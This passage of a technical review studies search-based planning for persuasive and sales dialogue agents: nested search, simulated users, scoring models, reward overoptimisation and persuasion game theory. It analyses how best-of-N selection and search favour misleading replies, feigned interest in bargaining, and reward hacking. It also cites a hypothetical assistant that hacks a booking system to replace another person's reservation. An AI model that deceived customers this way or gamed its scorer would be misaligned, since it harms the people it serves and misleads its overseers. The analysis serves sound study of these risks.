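For each act *a* in the best conversation, the planner raises that act's weight by α × (1 − *P*(*a*)) and lowers the weight of every other act *b* by α × *P*(*b*), where α is the step size. The less probable a successful act was, the more its weight rises.

A one-level search simulates up to ten conversations. A two-level search runs the one-level search up to ten times and learns from the best result of each run, so a single reply can require a hundred simulated conversations. Both stop early if the results stop improving.

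Wang and colleagues reran GDP-ZERO for comparison, with all the planners using GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 judged whether the planned reply was better than ChatGPT's.

| Planner | Charity: time per reply | Charity: win rate | Emotional support: time per reply | Emotional support: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP-ZERO, 50 simulations | 636 s | 58.7% | 431 s | 52.0% |
| Nested, one level | 239 s | 68.6% | 287 s | 63.4% |
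| Nested, two levels | 1,039 s | 77.5% | 1,033 s | 74.5% |

One level was both faster and better than GDP-ZERO. The second level added about ten points and brought the wait to over 17 minutes.

These searches give a successful conversation 1 point, minus 0.001 for each turn. In a test where the agent haggled as the buyer of second-hand goods, adding the second level with ChatGPT cut the average length from 3.11 turns to 2.61, but the agent got worse prices. Its price score, where 0 means paying the seller's target price and 1 means paying the buyer's, fell from 0.64 to 0.52. The scoring may explain this, because it rewards closing a deal quickly and gives no credit for a better price. With GPT-4o-mini the price score barely changed, so the effect isn't consistent.

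A follow-up, *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the planner a description of the person it is talking to, and the search simulates the conversation with that particular personality. The paper tests this with 300 simulated users who have different personality traits and ways of making decisions. These users could resist when bargaining or asked to donate, for instance by stalling or questioning the charity's honesty. In the bargaining task, the system's price score was 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the best earlier system on the same language model, a 56.41% improvement. In the charity task, it persuaded 98.5% of the simulated users to donate, and all of them when it ran on GPT-4o-mini.

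Success rates this high reflect the simulated users as much as the planner. Both papers used simulated users in the dialogues and had people judge samples of the results. The 2026 planner also receives the user's profile. A deployed agent would have to infer the profile from the conversation or get it from stored data, and a wrong profile could make the simulations worse.

### Newer models and faster hardware

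A newer model shortened GDP-ZERO's delay by only 14%. Fifty simulations originally took 740 seconds on the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, and took 636 seconds in a rerun on GPT-4o-mini.

The 740 seconds for fifty simulations are a little puzzling. With up to 20 simulations, GDP-ZERO needed about 3.7 seconds for each, and at that rate fifty would have taken about three minutes. Yu and colleagues mention limits on how fast OpenAI's service accepted requests, which may have caused some of the extra delay. The rerun was nearly as slow, so the search itself may also have added to the delay, as later simulations go deeper into the tree and need more messages.

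GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so this comparison doesn't show how long the search would take on the models and chips of late 2026. But the whole process would have to run about 127 times faster to take five seconds instead of 636.

Running simulations in parallel is a more promising route. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a parallel version built into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Stopping a search as soon as it finds a good answer helps in easy cases but does little when a search keeps going without making progress, and on a busy server such searches delay other requests. The parallel version addresses this problem. It substantially reduced the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, without making the answers less accurate. The tests used reasoning problems, where the search doesn't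 have to simulate a listener.

Plain rollouts gain even more from parallel computing. If a system writes a short message in half a second and can run fifty conversations at once, the 410-message search takes about 4.5 seconds plus scoring. The obstacle is then the price of the computation, which an operator may accept if a single sale brings in enough money. Delay doesn't matter for an agent that works by email, where nobody would notice a 17-minute wait.

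### Planning over numbers instead of words

Most of the time in a search goes into generating simulated messages. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by simulating how the meaning of the conversation changes without generating its words.

The planner SCOPE starts with five candidate replies. For each one, an existing model converts the conversation plus that reply into a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. Small networks trained on past chats predict how the numbers will change with each further message, and a scoring model estimates the reward at each point. The tree search runs entirely on these predictions. A rollout took 0.18 seconds on average, compared with 16.63 seconds when a language model wrote out the messages.

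SCOPE can optimise for any objective that a model can score from its numerical representation of the conversation. Chen and colleagues tested two. The first was to maximise the total length of the user's messages, a stand-in for engagement, which they note is of commercial interest because many services charge by the amount of text. The second was to minimise the harmfulness score of the whole conversation, including the user's side.

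With one second of planning, SCOPE beat ordinary tree search with 70 seconds on both objectives. But ordinary tree search takes 16.63 seconds per rollout, so it had time for only about four, too few to try each of the five candidates once. SCOPE itself fits only five or six rollouts into a second. The result shows that ordinary tree search is too slow to be useful at conversational speed, but not how SCOPE would compare with a tree search given enough time.

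On everyday conversation openers, simulated users wrote 148 more tokens (word fragments) over five turns with SCOPE, given three seconds of planning, than with a random choice among the candidates. Compared with the same random choice, simulating only the user's next message added 37 tokens, and always sending the longest candidate reduced the total by 72.

Looking further ahead helped SCOPE up to about four turns, after which the gains levelled off. Kulikov and colleagues had also found a peak at four turns in small talk, with a very different model. Chen and colleagues conclude that SCOPE doesn't need to search deeply. Alternatively, its predictions may be too inaccurate by then for more depth to help.

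A weakness of message length as an objective is that it counts users as more engaged when they write more because the assistant has confused or upset them. Chen and colleagues checked their measure by counting the user's questions, which rose from 2.99 to 3.31 per conversation, but confusion can also lead users to ask more questions.

The same search can be useful when the objective is to reduce harmfulness. When asked about love at first sight, the assistant had several innocuous replies to choose from. A filter that checked each reply separately flagged none of them, but SCOPE gave lower scores to those that mentioned an intense or physical connection, because in its training data such remarks sometimes led to sexual content later.

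SCOPE's faster predictions lose some of the meaning of the text, and they were less accurate for the user's messages than for the assistant's. All the users in the tests were simulated. SCOPE's logs would also contain only lists of numbers, so a reviewer would have no simulated conversations to read. With an ordinary rollout agent, a reviewer might be able to see in the logs that the agent keeps choosing replies that lead to a misunderstanding.

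### One call to a trained scorer

A designer can also skip the simulation and train a model to predict the outcome directly. With ten candidates, the agent then needs ten messages and ten scores, and no longer has to generate the other 400 messages.

DialogXpert, a 2025 system that Wang and colleagues used as a baseline in their 2026 paper, comes close to this. A language model proposes a few dialogue acts, and a small network estimates how well the conversation will end after each one. The network is trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its estimate at one turn to better match the reward and its own estimate at the next. On the charity task, DialogXpert succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the one-level nested search on the same language model and 98.5% for the two-level search. The comparison favours DialogXpert somewhat, because its simulated users were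 simpler.

Without the trained scoring network, the system's success rate in haggling fell from 97.5% to 87.5%. But the scorer has to be trained on many conversations with known outcomes, and retrained for each new objective, whereas a search that uses a language model can switch from donations to sales with a change of prompt. A trained scorer may also fail without warning on listeners unlike those in its training data, since it gives a score whether or not that data included anything similar.

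### Moving the search into training

The third option is to search only during training, as Baruch and colleagues did with their counselling agent. They ran seven rounds of training in two versions. The scoring model rated each candidate reply immediately in one version and after up to five further messages in the other. The table gives the average final score in conversations with 96 simulated patients. The untrained model scored 3.45.

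| Training round | No look-ahead | Five messages of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.66 | 3.71 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| 5 | 3.61 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 3.64 | 3.88 |
| 7 | 3.57 | 3.98 |

Much of the improvement came from the training itself, since even the version without look-ahead beat the untrained model in every round. The version with look-ahead did better still in every round and was still improving at the end, while the other peaked in round four. But when Baruch and colleagues compared the best model of each kind, the difference in final score was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The rounds also aren't independent evidence, because each one continues from the previous round's model.

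The final score averages two questionnaires, one on satisfaction with the session and one on the relationship with the therapist. Only the relationship score was significantly higher with look-ahead, at 3.78 compared with 3.59. Several items on the relationship questionnaire measure whether the therapist shared its feelings, let the patient know when it was happy or sad, and made the patient feel close to it. A program can score well on these by claiming feelings it may not have. Baruch and colleagues don't report whether their agent did so, but the training would reward this kind of behaviour.

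Training a model on choices found by search keeps only part of the gain from live search. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, measured this loss in a related problem: deciding at each turn which of several language models should reply. With three Qwen models to choose from, the best single model met 77.6% of the simulated users' requirements. Live tree search raised this to 89.8%. A small network trained to imitate the search reached 83.3%, keeping a little under half of the gain. The proportion was similar with three Llama models.

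Some of the missing half of the gain may never have been real, because the researchers evaluated the live search with the same simulated user and scoring model that the search used.

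## Scoring candidate replies and the errors that search favours

Every search described so far ends with the agent sending the highest-scoring reply. The score can be wrong because the simulated listener reacts in ways that real people wouldn't, or because the scoring model evaluates the conversation that follows incorrectly. Picking the highest score favours replies whose scores have been raised by these errors, so the errors don't average out.

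### What the agent can use as a score

The most direct score is a measurable outcome, such as a sale, a price or a donation. Businesses usually record these anyway, so they are easy to obtain, but they are known only after the real conversation ends, so the agent has to predict them during the search. They also leave out anything that isn't recorded. For example, a sale counts the same whether the customer keeps the headphones or returns them.

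Even an outcome that a program can check may not match what people would call success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agent passes if the company's database ends up exactly as expected. The people considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

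A trained reward model predicts an outcome from the text of a conversation. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a fundraising agent using three small networks that predict whether the listener will agree to donate, how much they will give, and whether they will change their mind. The first two predictions raise the reward and the third lowers it. The networks need little compute and were trained on a public set of 1,017 conversations. None of the three predictions depends on whether the agent told the truth. The penalty for a change of mind discourages pledges that people later take back, but an agent could reduce those by explaining more clearly or by applying more pressure.

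A language model can also act as the judge, which takes only a prompt. But when Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that the participants had also rated, it gave much higher ratings than they did for how the agent came across. Its ratings of the agent's human-likeness were 1.11 points higher, more than half the length of the scale. It gave slightly lower ratings than the participants for whether the agent had completed the task.

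Human ratings are the usual standard for judging other scores, and the most expensive to collect. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 rated conversations for about $10,000, or $11 each, and a typical conversation took more than 20 minutes. An agent that simulates fifty conversations before each reply can't have people rate them all, so developers use human ratings to train or check a cheaper score. People also disagree. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases.

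People can only rate what they can see. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation. The user sees only the confirmed table and gives a thumbs up. A customer who has just bought the headphones would probably rate the shop's assistant highly too.

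### How an agent simulates the listener

The easiest simulated listener to set up is a language model prompted to play a role, such as a customer who wants headphones for the train. Models trained as assistants don't always stay in role. In a sample conversation that Zeng and colleagues published, the fundraiser asks the simulated donor how much it would like to give. The donor replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and explaining how many children that would feed.

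A more detailed prompt can include a persona or profile. Dou and colleagues described each simulated user's knowledge, preferences and habits, such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. With these profiles, ratings of assistants from simulated conversations matched human ratings more closely. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

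A search agent would probably gain less from profiles than these figures suggest, because Dou and colleagues extracted each real person's profile from that person's finished conversation. The correlations also use averages over groups of conversations, but an agent has to compare individual replies, where there is much more noise.

Another approach is to represent the listener's beliefs explicitly and update them with a formula. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a chatbot that did this while arguing with British people about whether universities should charge £9,000 a year. The chatbot chose from a fixed set of 146 arguments, and people answered by picking counterarguments from a menu. For each argument, the listener model included a distribution of how strongly people believe it, as well as the concerns it touches on, such as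 student debt or fairness.

To simulate an answer, the program samples whether the listener believes each available counterargument. It ranks the believed ones by how strongly the listener holds them and how much the concerns they raise matter to the listener. It then keeps a random number of them from the top of the list, because people don't always say everything they think. An objection reduces the listener's belief in the argument it attacks. If the listener believes an argument at 0.8 and an objection to it at 0.6, belief in the argument falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, and a good answer to the objection can raise it again. A simulated dialogue scores well if the chatbot's arguments address the listener's main concerns and the listener ends up believing the chatbot's position.

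With 1,000 simulations of this kind, Monte Carlo tree search took 0.5 to 5 seconds per reply, because the program didn't have to write any text. Gathering the data took more work, since Hadoux and colleagues collected about 1,670 questionnaire responses to model listeners on this one topic.

Hadoux and colleagues then compared the search with a chatbot that chose its counterarguments at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 126 people who talked to the search chatbot moved 0.162 points towards its position on average, and the 119 who talked to the random one moved 0.139. Only the first change was statistically significant, which they take as evidence for the search. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ, and the gap between them was only 0.023 points. In the dialogues where the chatbot had answered every objection, the random one moved people more,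 by 0.203 points compared with 0.165. The trial shows that tree search with an explicit model of the listener is fast enough to use, but gives little reason to think that it persuaded people better than choosing counterarguments at random.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. A language model breaks each message into separate claims, a network of related beliefs updates its probabilities, and the language model writes the listener's reply. They tested this listener, and one that was only prompted, against GPT-5 and against a script that simply repeated that the statement was true (or false). On a scale from 0 to 1, the script moved the belief-network listener 0.069 less than GPT-5's arguments did, but it moved the prompted listener 0.076 more. In one conversation about internet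 censorship, the prompted listener's belief ended at 0.03 with GPT-5's arguments and at 0.92 with the script.

The repetitive script ranked second of six persuaders with the prompted listener and last with the belief network. An agent that searched against the prompted listener could therefore rate repetition as a very effective tactic. The comparison involved no people, so it assumes that repetition alone wouldn't persuade them, which seems safe for a four-turn debate.

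A designer can also vary how the listener reasons. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave language models equations for how people update their beliefs. One of them is

new belief = *χ* × old belief + (1 − *χ*) × the belief a perfectly rational person would reach

where *χ* measures stubbornness. Someone who starts at 0.3, hears evidence that justifies 0.8, and has a *χ* of 0.5 ends up at 0.55. Large models could follow such equations from a prompt, while small ones often needed training. Small persuader models that had practised on a mix of listeners changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that had practised only on rational ones. The listeners in these tests were also models, so the gain may not carry over to people.

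### Simulated users compared with real ones

Several recent studies have compared simulated users with real people in the same situations. Zhou and colleagues had 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks as their human participants, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered the details it needed and seldom got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

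More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Asking for realism didn't work well either. When the researchers added their findings about human customers to GPT-5-mini's prompt, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulation methods with 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 subject areas. The simulated users generally gave more praise and disclosed more about themselves than real users did. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real behaviour overall, although some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data.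 In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM was less realistic than most of the general models, which suggests that a simulator that is realistic in one setting may not be in another.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is probably luck, since an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes gets right.

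The errors also varied by dialect. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent that plans with such a simulator would misjudge the second group more often.

These studies measure whether an agent completes a task or sounds realistic, and persuasion may be harder to simulate. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models separately judged each reply in 3,016 pairs, where one reply had succeeded and the other had not. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this error reflects how hard it is for anyone to predict what will change a stranger's mind. But people were more often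 persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to credentials and too little to emotion. A search would exploit these biases by choosing replies that models rate as persuasive.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose an agent drafts ten equally good replies, and its scoring model adds a random error to each score. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The agent sends the reply with the highest score, which here is the one with the highest error. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54*s*, so the agent overrates the reply it sends by that amount on average, even though its scoring model is unbiased.

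In the bargaining program, some of this error came from using only five rollouts per reply. If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 3 points, an average of five has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, and the agent would overrate the highest-scoring of ten equally good replies by about 2.1 points on average. With fifty rollouts per reply, it would overrate that reply by about 0.65 points.

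When the replies really differ, some of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality has a standard deviation of *q*, also on a bell curve, the real share of the winner's lead over the average reply is

*q*² / (*q*² + *s*²)

If *q* and *s* are equal, the agent still gains by searching, but only half of its apparent lead is real.

This version of the problem is harmless, but the errors of real scoring models are often tied to features of a reply, such as length, flattery or repetition, and more rollouts don't remove them. A few replies may also have much larger errors than a bell curve would predict. The more drafts the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one of these replies, and that reply's large lead in score may be entirely error.

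### The bargaining turn with a more realistic partner

In the worked example of a bargaining turn, the agent chose between accepting an offer worth 6 points (reply A), demanding more (B), and pretending to want a worthless book (C). C had the highest score, 7.75, because the simulated partner never walked away after that reply.

Suppose real partners walk away from C half the time because they feel the agent is wasting their time. The value of C then falls to 0.5 × 7.75, or about 3.9 points. If they also walk away from B half the time, B is worth 4.5 points, and plain acceptance becomes the best reply at 6 points. The agent still sends C because it scores C at 7.75 points, but it gets about half that on average.

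C is better than A only if fewer than about 23% of partners walk away. Four rollouts are too few to estimate that rate well. But if the simulated partner never gets annoyed, a thousand rollouts would only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Lewis and colleagues saw this kind of error with real people, who refused deals that the simulated partner would have accepted.

### What the best-of-N bound covers

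Best-of-N can't move an agent arbitrarily far from its base model, the model that writes the drafts. Researchers measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible reply, this takes the logarithm of how much more likely selection makes it, then averages over the replies the agent actually sends. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

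log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

With 12 drafts this is 2.48 − 0.92, or about 1.57 nats. The bound holds whatever the score measures, because the agent can only choose among drafts that the base model wrote independently. It therefore covers plain rollouts, but it doesn't directly cover a planner like GDP-ZERO, which prompts its model for particular tactics.

A small divergence does not guarantee safety, because it does not limit how harmful a rare reply can be. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a damaging lie, and the scoring model always ranks the lie highest because it increases sales. With 12 drafts, the agent sends a lie about 1.2% of the time, nearly 12 times as often as the base model would. A service that sends a million replies a day would send about 11,900 lies instead of 1,000, even though the divergence stays within the bound.

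| Drafts (*N*) | Overrating of the winner if all are equally good | Bound in nats | Chance of sending the one-in-a-thousand lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 1.63*s* | 1.57 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 3.62 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* | 5.91 | 63.2% |

The bound also applies to one reply at a time. If the agent chooses ten replies in a conversation, each from 12 drafts, the total can reach 15.7 nats.

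### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, means that selecting harder for a score makes the true result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected replies with the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising as the number of drafts grew, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the large model's score roughly followed

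*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence from the base model, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If *α* were four times *β*, the peak would come at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts. Larger reward models delayed the decline.

More recent work on best-of-N finds the same pattern. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) traces it to unusual replies, which an agent finds only by writing many drafts and on which a reward model makes its largest errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the problem arises whenever *N* is large enough. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts increased. With a penalty on replies unfamiliar to the reward model,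 accuracy kept improving.

Researchers can see where the curve turns down on mathematics problems because they can check the answers, but a sales conversation has no correct answer to check. If the shop measures only its scoring model's prediction of a sale, it will see the score rise with every extra draft. Tracking real sales would reveal some of the errors, but not those where a reply misleads a customer into buying.

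### When looking further ahead helps

Looking further ahead corrects an error when the immediate score misses a consequence that the simulated listener predicts correctly. In the bargaining turn, a judge that scored only the next message might rate B highly for being firm. A simulation in which the partner walks away would show that firmness loses points. Looking ahead also lets the agent score a result, such as a deal or no deal, instead of guessing how well the conversation is going.

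Errors compound when the simulated listener is wrong in the same direction on every turn. Suppose it stays in the conversation after 95% of pushy messages, while real people stay after 85%. These numbers are invented, but they match the direction of the error that Zhou and colleagues found. After one message, the simulation overestimates the share of people still there by ten percentage points. After four, it predicts 81% when the true figure is 52%, and after eight, it predicts 66% when the true figure is 27%. The agent therefore overrates a plan more with each pushy message the plan contains.

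Unsystematic errors matter too, because long simulated conversations usually end in more varied ways than short ones. Unless the agent also runs more rollouts, this increases *s* and makes the agent overrate the winning reply by more.

Searching again after every real reply limits the damage. If the customer turns out to be irritated, the agent can take that into account when choosing its next reply. This works only for mistakes the agent can still undo. It can't bargain with someone who has left, and a customer who has bought the headphones on a false impression gives the agent no sign that anything went wrong.

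The useful search depth depends on how quickly the listener model's predictions become inaccurate, which a designer can measure by comparing simulated and real conversations turn by turn. The limit of about four turns in the small-talk and SCOPE experiments is specific to their models. A better simulator could make deeper search worthwhile, but it would also make the agent better at pursuing a badly chosen objective. Dragan argues that imperfect learned goals become much more dangerous once systems can plan well in new situations.

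### When one model simulates and judges

Many evaluations use the same language model, or closely related models, as both the listener and the judge. In Preference Tree Optimization, GPT-3.5 also graded the final tests. An error that helps a reply get selected during the search can then raise its grade as well, and the evaluation won't detect the error.

Suppose a second judge is as noisy as the first, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the agent drafts ten equally good replies, the formula for the winner's error implies that the second judge overrates the winner by *ρ* × 1.54*s* on average. The evaluation correctly shows no average improvement when the judges' errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), but it shows a false improvement of 0.77*s* when *ρ* = 0.5 and 1.54*s* when the errors are identical (*ρ* = 1).

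Switching to another company's model may not bring *ρ* close to zero. In the forum study, Chen and colleagues found that the eight models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

Models may not favour work just because they produced it. Dou and colleagues tested five models as raters of finished documents and found no sign that any of them preferred documents its own assistant had helped to write. But a judge without this bias can still apply the same standard of good conversation as the simulator. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated the quality of users' messages, giving simulated users an average of 0.851 and the human reference set 0.772. Much of the gap came from the simulated users' longer conversations and smoother style. The two groups scored almost equally on clarity and awareness of context.

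The same caution applies to tests of the simulators. Moore and colleagues report that their belief-network listener scored 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the prompted listener. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote the listener's messages. The simulators differed much less when tested against real people's final beliefs. The belief network's average error was 0.143 and the prompted listener's was 0.145, while predicting one person's beliefs from those of another who had started out with similar views gave an error of 0.151.

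## How selection misleads when the speaker knows more than the listener

An agent that chooses its responses by search can mislead a listener even when its predictions are accurate. This can happen whenever the agent knows something the listener doesn't and has a different objective from the listener's. A small example shows who gains and who loses.

### One product, four outcomes

A product suits 30% of customers. The agent knows whether it suits the customer it is talking to, but the customer knows only the 30% figure. She gains 1 from a suitable purchase, loses 1 from an unsuitable one and gets 0 if she doesn't buy, so she buys if she thinks the product is at least 50% likely to suit her. The agent's objective is to make the sale, whether or not the product suits her.

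| What the agent does | What the customer does | Sales | Customer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the product only when it suits | Follows the advice | 30% | 0.3 |
| Always recommends it | Follows the advice | 100% | −0.4 |
| Always recommends it | Ignores the advice | 0% | 0 |
| Recommends it in every suitable case and 3 of 7 unsuitable ones, by a rule she knows | Follows the advice | 60% | 0 |

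In both of the first two rows, the customer assumes that the agent recommends only what suits her. This is true in the first row and false in the second. When she hears a recommendation, she can't tell from that one conversation which row she is in.

### A customer who knows the motive

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. The third row shows the outcome of cheap talk when the customer knows that the agent always wants a sale. If some message persuaded customers to buy, the agent would send it to everyone. The message would then carry no information about suitability, so the chance would still be 30% and a sensible customer wouldn't buy. In *Lecture 4*, an MIT game theory lecture, Wolitzky (2024) lists a sender who always wants the listener to take the same action among the cases where talk conveys nothing.

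The sceptical customer avoids the loss of 0.4, but she also misses the gain of 0.3 that an honest agent would have given her. The agent loses too, since it would have sold to 30% of customers by advising them honestly.

When the speaker's and listener's interests only partly conflict, the speaker still conveys some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, Crawford and Sobel showed that the better-informed speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

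One of Wolitzky's examples shows why the reports are so coarse. Put into dollars, customers' ideal spending is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the agent wants each customer to spend $10 more than her ideal. For both sides, a miss twice as large is more than twice as bad. If customers believed exact figures, the agent would add $10 to each one, so it can credibly say only whether a customer's ideal is under or over $30. Customers then spend $15 or $65, the middle of each range. For a customer whose ideal is $30, the agent wants $40, and both amounts miss that by $25, so it has no reason to misreport her. With a bias of $5, the agent could credibly distinguish three ranges, and with a bias of $25 or more, it could convey nothing.

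### A customer who knows the rule

The last row of the table comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In the paper's model, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. The paper gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the full result. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, yet convicts 60% of all defendants.

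To find the best rule for the shop, let *q* be the share of unsuitable cases in which the agent recommends the product anyway. When the customer hears a recommendation, the chance that the product suits her is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *q*)

Suppose the agent recommends the product to every customer it suits and to a fraction *q* of those it doesn't. The probability that a recommended product suits the customer is then at least one half if *q* is no more than 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the agent recommends the product to the 30% of customers it suits and to another 30% it doesn't. A customer who gets a recommendation is indifferent between buying and not buying, while one who gets none knows the product is unsuitable. Customers do as well on average as they would with no advice, so the agent gets all the benefit of the information.

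The rule works only if the agent can't abandon it, because once customers act on recommendations, the agent could sell more by recommending the product to everyone. In this example, commitment raises sales from 0 to 60%. More generally, *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, apart from exceptional cases, senders who care only about the receiver's action benefit from commitment exactly when their best committed rule involves chance. The rule here involves chance because the agent randomly recommends the product in 3 of 7 unsuitable cases.

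### An agent whose rule is hidden

Neither Kamenica and Gentzkow's model nor the cheap-talk model quite fits a deployed agent. Software resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's committed sender, because it applies the same selection procedure in every conversation until someone changes it. But they assume that the receiver sees the rule, and a customer usually doesn't know how many drafts the agent wrote or what it scored them for. The cheap-talk model allows the rule to be hidden but assumes that the customer understands the motive, whereas most of the people the chatbot steered in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment noticed no bias.

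The trusting customer in the second row is therefore often the closest match. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't gain more in other communication games than under commitment, which here limits sales to 60%. But their proof assumes that the receiver correctly anticipates the sender's behaviour. A customer who wrongly believes that the agent is honest fails to do this, so the agent can sell to 100% of such customers.

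Customers could instead learn about the rule from the agent's record. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a buyer who sees only how often a seller recommends its goods. If the seller cares only about making sales, the 60% rule survives, because the seller gains nothing by changing which customers get the recommendation. But a used-car dealer who would rather keep the good cars could fail all of them and pass an equal number of bad ones without changing the published rate, and buyers who foresee this won't buy. Lin and Liu contrast the dealer with a school that has no reason to make such swaps because it gains more from placing able students than weak ones, and a shop that pays for returns is more like the school.

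Customers can learn more from a record of how past recommendations turned out. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) studies a receiver who can't see the sender's rule for choosing messages and doesn't think about the sender's motives, but estimates how reliable each message is from a sample of past cases. In many problems where the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, the receiver does better with a limited sample than an unlimited one.

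In the product example, suppose each customer sees the results of 20 randomly chosen past recommendations and buys if at least 10 suited. If the agent recommends the product in 3 of every 7 unsuitable cases, half of its recommendations suit, but the record passes only 59% of the time and sales come to about 35%. If it recommends in only 2 of every 7, the record passes 87% of the time, sales rise to 44% and customers gain about 0.09 on average. With a very long record, the agent could safely go almost to 3 of every 7, and customers would gain almost nothing. But a small record can also reduce what the sender reveals. Sood and Best show that it can lead a sender to group a rare situation with a common one, even if both sides want the same thing.

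An agent can also tell the listener what rule it follows. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models told the listener how likely they were to lie, for instance that a seller with a bad car would be dishonest 80% of the time. With GPT-5 as the persuader, listeners that were also language models accepted in 98% of cases when a version spelled out the probability calculation, compared with 63% for a simple baseline. But nothing in a conversation forces the agent to keep to the rate it states. An agent that claimed to recommend in 3 of 7 unsuitable cases, and then recommended in all of them, would leave customers who believed it at −0.4.

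### What more drafts do

An agent doesn't need a dishonest rule to end up in the second row. Take one whose language model is mostly honest. In suitable cases it always recommends the product. In unsuitable cases, 95% of its drafts say that the product doesn't suit and 5% mislead, perhaps by changing the subject to comfort. The scoring model predicts sales, so it ranks a misleading draft above an honest one. With *N* independent drafts, the agent sends a misleading reply in an unsuitable case with probability

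1 − 0.95^*N*

If customers trust the agent, the results are as follows.

| Drafts (*N*) | Misleading reply in unsuitable cases | Sales | Purchases that suit | Customer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 34% | 90% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 23% | 46% | 65% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 40% | 58% | 52% | 0.02 |
| 12 | 46% | 62% | 48% | −0.02 |
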